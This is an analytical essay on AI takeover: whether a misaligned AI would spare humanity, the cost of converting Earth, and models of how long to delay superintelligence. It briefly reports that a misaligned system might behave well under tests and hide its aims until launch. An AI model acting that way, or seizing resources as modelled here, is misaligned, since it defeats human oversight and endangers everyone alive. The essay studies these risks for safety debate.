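An AI that didn't care about people might still find them useful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. Economists would add the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

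Yudkowsky answers that the law of comparative advantage assumes both sides go on existing. It doesn't show that a worker produces more than someone else could with the worker's land. After cars arrived, most horses' work was worth less than their hay. Figures for sunlight support his argument. The Earth receives about 22 million watts of sunlight per person, which at 20% efficiency could run more than 4,000 one-kilowatt robots. The sunlight on cropland alone, about 2,000 square metres per person, could run about 70. Few people could earn enough to pay for that energy.

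Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, replied that when an AI takes things by force, its victims fight back and other AIs learn not to trust it. He noted that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no good reason to. This argument is persuasive while several AIs of similar strength depend on shared laws. It fails if one system can kill everyone with almost no effort or risk. In that case, the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares applies, and the agent trades only as long as trading gets it more than taking would.

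Caution might also lead an AI to spare us. It could suspect that it was in a simulation designed to test how it treated its creators, or that it would one day meet aliens who judged it by its past conduct. Since sparing the Earth would mean giving up only half a billionth of the Sun's light, a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough punishment might be enough to persuade it. Christiano gives some weight to bargains of this sort, including the possibility that distant civilisations would offer something in return for our survival. Soares regards them as exotic. He grants that an AI might sell stored copies of our brains to aliens, but he counts that as death.

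When the probabilities are this small, a tester who rewards ruthless efficiency is just as easy to imagine, so the argument needs some reason to think that kind testers are more common. Christiano offers a partial reason, which is that any evolved civilisation would care about its own survival and might reward AIs that had spared the civilisations that created them.

### The Earth is cheapest to spare after it has been used

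The figure of half a billionth applies to an AI that already captures the rest of the Sun's output. Industry starts on the Earth's surface, where leaving room for people means giving up a much larger share of the available energy. Solar panels on 5% of the land would supply about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, while Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could provide at most 10¹⁶ watts. An AI that had no industry in space and used only that 5% of the land would give up 97% of the energy within its reach.

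That sacrifice is temporary, so the delay is what matters. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt similarly thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Whether this is right depends on where industry grows faster. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm doubles about every eight months, while Binder's robot economy on Earth takes about a year. With those figures, new equipment is more useful on Mercury, and an AI would lose little by moving out early. But if factories on Earth could double every few weeks while the swarm still took eight months, five more doublings on Earth would let the swarm start at 32 times the size. That would save more than three years of growth in space, so "a month" looks optimistic.

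Even a month's delay could matter a great deal if AIs are racing each other. If industry doubles once a year, an AI that waits a month for humanity's sake falls 6% behind its rivals. If industry doubles every month, it ends up half their size. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that spared people could then lose a large share of all resources instead of a billionth. An AI without rivals would have less reason to hurry, but people would also have less protection from it if it didn't care about them.

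Leaving a gap in the swarm later on would not be enough either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the Earth would receive about as much waste heat from the swarm as it normally gets from sunlight, and that the two together could raise the average temperature to around 85 °C. The builders would have to direct the waste heat elsewhere or shield the planet from it. This would take few resources compared with building the swarm, but the Earth would survive only if somebody designed the project to protect it.

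### Conversion by an AI that does care

Even an AI with good intentions might convert the Earth. McRedmond's "astronomical sacrifice dilemma" concerns an AI that reliably follows an instruction to create as much human value as possible with all the energy it can reach. By Bostrom's cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses 10¹⁴ potential human lives, over 12,000 times the number of people now alive. So if using up the resources that keep present people alive would speed up the expansion by even a second, the AI would have to use them up to follow its instruction. Even stopping to ask people whether they would like to become uploads would take too long.

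In the earlier model's terms, present people are a region with a small Δu. The AI values them, but it values what it could make from their planet much more. At 20 watts per brain, the sunlight reaching the Earth could power a million minds for every person alive today.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, uses the word "utilitronium" for matter and energy arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. He argues that classical utilitarianism seems to require converting everything within reach into it. The result might contain no people, or nothing anyone would recognise as a life.

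The main moral theories disagree sharply here:

- **Total utilitarianism** ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people who don't yet exist. It approves of the sacrifice if the new minds are conscious and happy enough. Doubt about their consciousness is not much of a defence, since a 1% chance of a million happy minds still counts for 10,000.
- **Rights-based views** forbid killing people to benefit others, and usually hold that merely possible people have no claim to be created. They leave open whether eight billion people have a right to a whole planet, let alone to the Sun.
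- **Person-affecting views** hold that an outcome is better or worse only through what it does to particular people. Nobody suffers by never existing, so killing present people to make happier ones is a pure loss. Converting the Earth could be acceptable if present people benefited, for example through much longer lives as willing uploads.

The person-affecting verdict is less clear once digital minds exist, because they are then particular individuals with their own claims. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to such minds, and giving the minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The last option achieves 99.99% of what a total utilitarian wants. It could also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything,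 because the total would be so much larger than today's wealth.

0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so sparing the Earth would take only a small fraction of that share. A strict total utilitarian would still object to losing 0.01%, because 0.01% of an enormous future is an enormous number of lives. But before anyone has control, even that utilitarian has a good reason to agree to give it up. People who expected to be sacrificed would fight the project, so a binding promise to spare them would be worth making if it raised the project's chance of success by more than 0.01 percentage points. That reason no longer applies once the AI is in control, so the promise has to be one it can't go back on.

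If people stayed in charge, they might not want much conversion. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that under any vaguely democratic system most people would want to live on Earth in their own bodies, and thinks humanity would dismantle the Sun only under something like a fanatical dictatorship. That seems right about the Sun but is less obvious for Mercury, since few voters would mind losing it.

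### Those who welcome successors

Some writers accept or welcome the end of human dominance. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and thought people should take pride in them as parents do in their children. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

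Hugo de Garis went further in *The Artilect War* (2005). He expected a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, and he largely sympathized with the Cosmists despite the danger to humanity. According to Fox, Eliezer Yudkowsky might also have welcomed universal computronium before 2001.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they too are suspicious of "speciesism" towards AI. But they argue that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin the hopes of people who want worthy successors, as well as killing those now alive.

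Moravec's picture of machines as humanity's children assumes that they inherit something from humans. A solar system of computers searching for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be extremely intelligent, but it might contain no experience, friendship or curiosity about anything else. Someone who values only intelligence can accept that result, but anyone who hopes for successors with good lives needs evidence about what the machines would feel and want, which their greater skill at designing things does not provide.

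Succession doesn't require anyone's death, either. Moravec's descendants could have every other planet and nearly all the sunlight while their parents kept the Earth.

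## What a year of delay costs the far future

The figure behind McRedmond's dilemma, 10¹⁴ potential lives for every second of delay, comes from Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimated how many people could live on the resources that go unused while nobody settles space. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars.

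The 10¹⁴ assumes that people keep their biological bodies. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could support 10²³ at a time, and each century of waiting would forgo that many lives. Bostrom's higher figure assumes that minds can run on computers. He reckoned that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds, and each second of delay would forgo about 10²⁹ lives. (He rounded both figures up about threefold, which hardly matters at this scale.)

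Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades, so whether settlement ever happens matters far more than when it starts. He estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

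### How small the yearly loss is

A year's delay could lose a huge number of lives, but only a tiny share of those the supercluster could support. If its stars stay usable for 10 billion years, that share is one part in 10 billion. This holds for both of Bostrom's estimates because the number of people per star cancels out.

Paul Christiano reached the same figure in 2013 with a more general argument, which Pablo and Leo summarise in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste. Because the universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. This is only a starting guess, since something that has lasted a long time can still be about to end, but the rates at which stars burn and space expands seem consistent with it.

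The expansion of space allows a more exact calculation. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, finds that light leaving the Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. Galaxies beyond that distance are already out of reach. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, and volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so:

yearly loss = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5 billion

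Each year of delay would lose about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Slower ships could reach fewer galaxies, but the fraction lost each year would be nearly the same. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion would lose about 20%. A 1% loss would take 50 million years, so Bostrom's figure of "more than 10 million years" was cautious.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejected "a grand strategy of haste" because the relative loss from delay is so small. His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it doesn't, the limits would need to be recalculated.

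Uncollected starlight could be an even smaller loss. The Sun turns about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year, and a civilisation that could extract energy directly from matter would still have the rest. If the future instead depended on collecting starlight as it arrived, Ord's estimate would rise only to about one part in 4 billion.

A small gain in ship speed could make up for a year's delay. Ord notes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made ships faster by one part in 5 billion. A third of that gain would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) compares arrival times. Over a billion light years, a ship that leaves a year later but travels about one part in a billion faster arrives first.

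A year's delay loses more if other civilisations are competing for the same space. Suppose civilisations arise on average D light years apart, expand at a fraction f of the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. Ord has estimated informally that a civilisation that delays by a year would then lose about 3f/D of what it could have reached. If D is a billion light years and f is close to 1, that is about 1 part in 300 million. For the loss to be one part in a million, civilisations would have to be only about three million light years apart, roughly the distance to the nearest large galaxy. Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the reachable universe. If others did get there first, the loss on the impersonal view would depend on what they did with the space, since their lives would count too.

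### A model of one year's delay

To compare these losses with everything else a delay does, one can write the value of delaying the transition by a year as

u + (change in p) × W − c × p × W

Here u is the value of a year of the pre-transition world, p the chance that the transition has a good outcome, W the value of that outcome, and c the fraction of W lost in a year of delay. A bad outcome counts as zero for now.

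As an illustration, let a good outcome be worth a trillion years of the present world. Let c be 1 in 5 billion, except in the last row, where rival civilisations raise it to 1 in 300 million. In years of the present world, the results are:

| Effect of a year's delay | Value |
|---|---|
| Postpones a conversion certain to leave nothing of value | +1 |
| Raises p from 50% to 50.1% | +1 billion |
| Lowers p from 50% to 49.9% | −1 billion |
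| Leaves p at 50% | −99 |
| Leaves p at 50%, with rivals | −1,700 |

If conversion is certain to leave nothing of value, p is zero and delay can't change it, so W drops out. Each year of delay is then worth exactly u, however many galaxies there are. Thirty years of delay are worth thirty more years of ordinary life for everyone. This is a good reason to delay, but one of ordinary size, and a delay that made those years miserable could be worth nothing.

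If the transition might go well, even a very small change in p outweighs the other effects of delay. With p at 50%, a gain of one part in 10 billion is enough to offset the loss of galaxies from a year's delay. Pablo and Leo similarly compare a decade's delay, which might lose a billionth of all attainable value, with a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, which would lose a thousandth.

But p can also fall during a delay, because civilisation could be destroyed before the transition happens. Fossils and humanity's long survival suggest that natural causes have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of wiping people out. Even the equivalent annual risk of 1 in 100,000 could reduce the future's expected value 50,000 times as much as a year of the expansion of space. War and engineered diseases are probably more dangerous. If all risks unrelated to AI together had a 0.1% chance each year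 of destroying civilisation, a year's delay would have to raise a 50% chance of a good transition by 0.05 percentage points to break even. What could happen on Earth during a delay therefore matters far more than the loss of galaxies that move out of reach.

If delay leaves p unchanged, whether it loses more value than it gains depends on how much better the future would be than the present. With p at 50% and c at 1 in 5 billion, delay loses more than it gains once a good outcome is worth more than 10 billion years of today's world. Futures of the size Bostrom described are worth far more than that. On his lower estimate, the supercluster would hold more than ten trillion times as many people as are alive now, so a year of delay that left p unchanged would lose trillions of times the value of a year of the present world.

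The answer reverses if the future is more modest. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, puts the end of the Earth's habitability about a billion years away. If a good transition only let people live here until then, as well as they live now, delaying it by a year would add a certain year of the present and remove a year from the end that has a 50% chance of mattering. The expected gain is half a year, even though the delay makes nobody safer.

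Any real delay, though, is very unlikely to leave p the same to ten decimal places. This case shows that even a tiny benefit or harm can determine whether a delay is justified or a mistake.

### When the end comes forward too

People who want faster progress usually argue that life tends to improve, so everyone gains if the improvements come sooner. Ord objects in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether everyone gains depends on how humanity ends.

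Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, sets out the mathematics. Imagine a curve showing how much value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and moving all progress forward by a year shifts the curve to the left. If v₀ is the value of a year now and vₑ the value of humanity's last year, the change in the total is approximately:

| Cause of humanity's end | Advancing all progress by a year | Delaying it by a year |
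|---|---|---|
| An outside event on a fixed date | vₑ − v₀ | v₀ − vₑ |
| Something that progress brings about | −v₀ | +v₀ |

If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the death of the Sun, advancing progress by a year removes one year like this one and adds another like humanity's final year. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses a year like this one without gaining another at the end, so there is less value in total even though people reach the good years sooner.

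Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad, and he describes one way the usual argument could still hold. If q is the chance that the end has a fixed date, advancing progress gains q × vₑ − v₀ on average, where vₑ is the value of a year at the end and v₀ is the value of a year now. If the last years would be ten times as good as the present, the gain is positive when q exceeds 10%. With Bostrom's populations, a q of one in ten trillion would be enough. The argument then relies on a very large future, as the case for avoiding catastrophe does, and any effect of faster progress on the risk of catastrophe would probably matter more than this gain.

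A conversion that destroyed everything of value would be the clearest example of an end that comes sooner because of progress. Reaching it a year sooner would take a year of life from some eight billion people for no gain. Better medicine and higher incomes before then would not make up for this, because people would have had them anyway, along with the extra year.

The result is different if faster progress gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Bostrom distinguishes "state risk", which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "transition risk", which comes with a particular step. Living with large nuclear arsenals is a state risk, so each additional year adds to the danger. Building the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. Building it sooner would reduce the time spent living with the arsenals if the system can make them harmless, but it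 wouldn't make the step itself safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which one reply in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* recommends. In their model, faster growth can raise the danger for a while but usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because the world spends less time at each level of technology and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. This is a serious answer to Ord if governments spend sensibly on safety and have time to react. It is weaker if the transition takes a few years, because people may not be able to turn their new wealth into protection before they need it.

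### Delaying AI without delaying everything else

Ord's calculation shifts science, medicine, the economy and moral attitudes in time by the same amount. If only AI were delayed, the others would keep developing, so the added years would be better than this one. If the value of a year rose by 2% annually, postponing the transition by thirty years would add as much value as about 41 years like the present one. Postponing all progress for the same period would add only thirty, because conditions would not improve.

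The two kinds of delay also affect p differently. Stopping all progress would stop research on controlling AI and any improvement in the institutions that would have to manage it. Delaying AI alone could leave time for both. Ord calls this kind of change differential progress. He points out that if advancing everything at once would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything.

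AI already contributes to drug discovery and engineering, so delaying it would slow some of the progress that makes the added years better. A narrow delay, limited to systems that could start an intelligence explosion, would slow this progress less than a ban on all new AI. Other technologies, including dangerous ones, would continue to improve during the delay. Whether a delay raises p therefore depends on what people do with the time.

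### If there is more suffering than happiness

The calculation so far treats the present world as good and a failed transition as worth zero. Some people reject one or both assumptions, which can reverse the result. When progress brings the end forward, Ord's formula gives a value of −v₀, which is a gain if v₀ is negative.

Ord's curves measure only humanity, and he explains in a discussion under *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that they are not meant to cover all the value in the universe. But converting the Earth would affect every animal on it. Farmers alone kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Wild animals are far more numerous, and many species produce thousands of young, nearly all of which soon starve or get eaten. If those animals can suffer, and if their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, u could be negative however good human life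 is.

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in that model, and the corrected version doesn't show which is greater. Nobody knows whether insects feel anything, and there are so many of them that the answer alone could determine whether u is positive or negative.

If u is negative, a conversion that left no minds would seem to be an improvement and each year of delay would seem to be a loss, but few people who worry about wild animals accept this. Many of them think that killing people is wrong whatever its effect on total welfare, or doubt their own estimates too much to act on them. A surviving civilisation might also learn to reduce suffering in nature, as David Pearce hopes. And instead of being empty, a converted world might run a million digital minds for every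 person alive today. If they suffered, that would be much worse than anything in the present world.

To include that possibility, let a bad outcome be worth −B instead of zero. A year of delay is then worth

u + (change in p) × (W + B) − c × (p × W − (1 − p) × B)

The last bracket is the expected value of the transition. It can be zero even when success is very likely. With a 90% chance of a good outcome, for example, it is zero if a bad outcome would be nine times as bad as the good one is good. If the expected value is negative, the last term becomes a gain from delay, because a civilisation full of suffering would also reach fewer galaxies if it started later.

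People who give suffering extra weight will usually get a larger B and a smaller W, so they have less reason to regret a delay. They also have more reason than others to care which kind of failure a delay would prevent. By their standards, a delay could be harmful if it made extinction less likely but cruel uses of digital minds more likely, and better protection for such minds could be valuable even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

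### Objections to the whole calculation

Economists often discount the future, which would greatly change the answer. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a future that starts a year later is worth 1% less, a loss 50 million times as large as the one from cosmic expansion. If p is 50%, a year's delay would have to raise it by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. Discounting would also remove nearly all the value in Bostrom's argument, because that value lies in the distant future. A life that starts in a thousand years would count for about one 20,000th of a life now.

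Ord replies that most reasons for discounting apply to money. A dollar is worth less to people who will be richer, but pain doesn't hurt less because it happens later. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, yet in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits. The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is a good reason to give the future less weight, but the model already includes the chance of failure in p. This reply seems right about how much people's lives matter, though it has less force for someone who thinks we have special duties to those who live near us in time.

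Another worry is that W is so large that someone could win the argument with any invented probability. If delay is worthwhile whenever it raises p by one part in 10 billion, someone could defend almost any policy by claiming an effect that small, and no evidence could refute the claim. The best reply is that the real disagreements are about much larger effects. Some people think a few years of safety research would reduce the danger by several percentage points, while others think a pause would increase it by as much. Both sides may be wrong, but their disagreement doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The threshold is low because the yearly loss is low, but neither figure shows whether a delay would raise p or lower it.

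W may be much too high if danger continues after the transition. If civilisation faced a one-in-six risk of destruction every century, it would last about six centuries on average, and most of the future Bostrom describes would never happen. Ord expects settlements scattered among many stars and galaxies to survive disasters far better than a single planet does, though he accepts that wars and ideologies could spread between them. A smaller W would mainly weaken the argument for hurrying. If a good outcome were worth only 6,000 years of the present world, the loss from a year of cosmic expansion would equal about 20 seconds of present life. The extra year on Earth would be worth far more than that, and delay would be a mistake only if it lowered p by more than about one part in 6,000.

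Views on which the number of people doesn't matter give a similar result for another reason. If value depends on the average quality of life at each time, losing three galaxies a year makes almost no difference as long as the people who do live are no worse off.

Many people don't think morality is about adding up value at all. Ord says his framework doesn't cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. On rights-based views, the 10²⁹ potential lives that Bostrom counts as lost with each second of delay usually have no claim on anyone, so the main far-future argument for speed no longer applies. There is still a strong argument for caution, because people alive now can reasonably object if a company risks their lives without asking them. But they can also object to waiting, because some who die during a delay might have lived much longer if a good transition had come in time.

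## What a year of delay is worth to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If a good transition would have saved them, delaying it causes deaths too. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should be willing to wait. Unlike in *Astronomical Waste*, he takes the person-affecting view, and he sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

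Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette because a patient who refuses surgery still has the disease and so, unlike someone who refuses to play roulette, is not safe.

### Why launching at a 97% risk could raise life expectancy

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching the system has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

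(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom warned that the result shows only what happens to life expectancy under his assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He invited the misreading to some extent, because the table with these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

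An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One reader suggested the treatments might reach only billionaires. If 3,000 of them lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 40.0005, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 0.001%.

### Waiting for a safer launch

The first calculation offers only two choices, now or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people can also wait, and Bostrom derives the delay that gives those now alive the longest expected lives:

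delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero.

Waiting benefits people now alive as long as a year of safety work raises their chance of a very long life by more than a year of ordinary deaths lowers it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 19%, wherever it started. Reaching that level takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and eight months from 20%.

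Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and a short wait is enough when it is fast. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, so that each year of life counts 3% less than the one before it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, because years beyond the first century count for very little. If the risk never fell, launching would be worthwhile only if that risk were below 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

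Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, which favours launching sooner. This effect has a limit, because even if life became 10,000 times better, people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it. It could therefore still be worth waiting for a lower risk.

The last change accounts for the fact that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which doubling the amount of good life ahead makes it about 67% more valuable. This makes people more cautious, which lengthens the delays again.

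*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays below for six combinations of risk and progress. Each column keeps the assumptions of those to its left, and the last row follows from the same assumptions.

| Starting risk, and its yearly fall | Years of life only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
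| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | No delay | 29 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| Highest risk worth taking if it never falls | 97% | 44% | 72% | About 61% |

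Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last column, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is 21% at launch, and one that starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year is 58%.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The averages also hide a conflict between people with different amounts of life left. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's first formula implies that someone with five years left should want to launch at once, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

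Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this priority would shorten the best delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and are less able to wait for a safer one. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Bostrom does not estimate how much shorter the delay would be.

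The effect reverses on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. An early launch then offers old people little and could deprive young people of the years that matter most, so the best delay becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because a good transition could remove many of the things that make old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to stay alive, but weak evidence on whether a thousandth year would be worth as much to them as an eightieth.

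### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He expects their progress to slow as the easier problems run out.

To calculate the best pause, he assumes that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the capability exists, at 25% for the next year, at 5% or 10% for the following five, and at 2% after that. In the version with 5%, if the capability existed today, the best pause would be:

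- 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%
- 1.3 years at 20% or 50%
- 6.3 years at 80%

The "swift" half comes from letting people choose how soon the capability arrives. Suppose it would normally take ten years, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get the capability immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before launching, which is 8.7 years earlier than without any intervention.

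These pauses depend heavily on Bostrom's assumptions. Those of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end exactly when he assumed progress would slow down. If the rapid progress lasted five years instead of little more than one, the best pause would often be several years too. Launching after a short pause would still be risky, since under his assumptions a 1.3-year pause lowers a 50% risk only to 26%.

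Bostrom also considers a version where nobody knows the starting risk and researchers test the system repeatedly. A dangerous system fails more often, so people launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In one of his scenarios, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after the capability arrives and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. But a system that recognised the tests could behave well until after the launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or abilities, and that researchers are finding early signs in current AI of the awareness this would require.

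### Deaths against risk in a single year

As a simple check, suppose that success would end all deaths at once. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it allowed only if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. That is tens of millions of times the reduction needed when future generations are also counted.

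The exact threshold is 0.75 × (1 − p) percentage points, where p is the risk at launch, because people who die during a delay would have died anyway if the launch had failed. At a 50% risk, the threshold is a little under 0.4 points.

If the cures took thirty years, the people who die this year would miss them with or without a delay. Those who would die because of the delay are people the cures would otherwise have saved soon after arriving. People now alive will be older by then, and perhaps 90 million of the remaining 6 billion will be dying each year, so the threshold rises to about 1.5 points.

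That count includes only people who would live to see the cures. It leaves out a 70-year-old who would have died in fifteen years, even though a failed launch would take those fifteen years away. Counting years of life instead of people corrects this. If success gave everyone 20 extra years, the 60 million people who died during a year's delay would lose a total of 1.2 billion years. A failed launch would take 60 years from each person, the 40 they already expect and the 20 extra, for a total of 480 billion. The loss from a year's delay is therefore 0.25% of the loss from a failed launch.

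| What success brings | What is counted | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| An end to all deaths, at once | Lives | 0.75 points |
| An end to all deaths, after 30 years | People who reach the cures | 1.5 points |
| 20 extra years each, at once | Years of life | 0.25 points |
| 20 extra years each, after 30 years | Years of life | 0.4 points |

The sum also shows a weakness in Bostrom's formula, which gives people the same chance of dying every year until the launch. For them to live another 40 years on average, that chance has to be 2.5%, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, so the formula overstates the loss from short delays and understates the loss from very long ones.

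A death rate of 1% a year is much closer to what people now alive will face over the next two decades, and using it changes some of his results a great deal. If only years of life count and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 17 for a starting risk of 50%, and from eight months to nearly nine years for a starting risk of 20%. For a starting risk of 5%, launching at once is still best.

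All these figures assume that only superintelligence can stop people dying of old age. One reader complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in detail but never estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would do so first. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer delay. If death rates had fallen to 1 in 1,400 by the time the capability existed, the best pause at a risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate of 1.5%.

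### How much risk wealth is worth

Bostrom's results depend on longer lives, but economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. How long should a planner who wants the greatest total well-being keep using it? If consumption c grows at rate g, the yearly risk is δ and u(c) is the well-being that people get from their consumption, the planner should stop when

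u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and would lose more by dying.

Suppose that AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. The planner should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would be 4%.

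By Bostrom's summary, Jones's main result is that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. In the same example, under the more cautious assumption, even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk to everyone's life of only about 14%, because well-being can't rise far above its present level. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the limit would be 57%.

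In Damon Binder's 2021 timing model, the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from other causes. For humanity as a whole, that is the risk of extinction from something other than AI, and for people now alive it is their own chance of dying, which is much higher. So people who care about the far future should usually be willing to wait longer.

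### What changes if the transition converts the Earth

Bostrom's limit of 97% applies to the risk that everyone dies. He points out that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%". But the higher limit holds only if the survivors get the life-extending medicine.

Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over. If the other half lived for another 1,400 years, the average across everyone now alive would be 700 further years, far more than today's 40. If the survivors lived out ordinary lives in shelters, the average would be 20. They would need more than 80 further years each for the average to exceed today's. An AI that kept people alive out of slight concern might also cure their ageing, since that would take few of its resources, but the argument for survival doesn't guarantee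 this.

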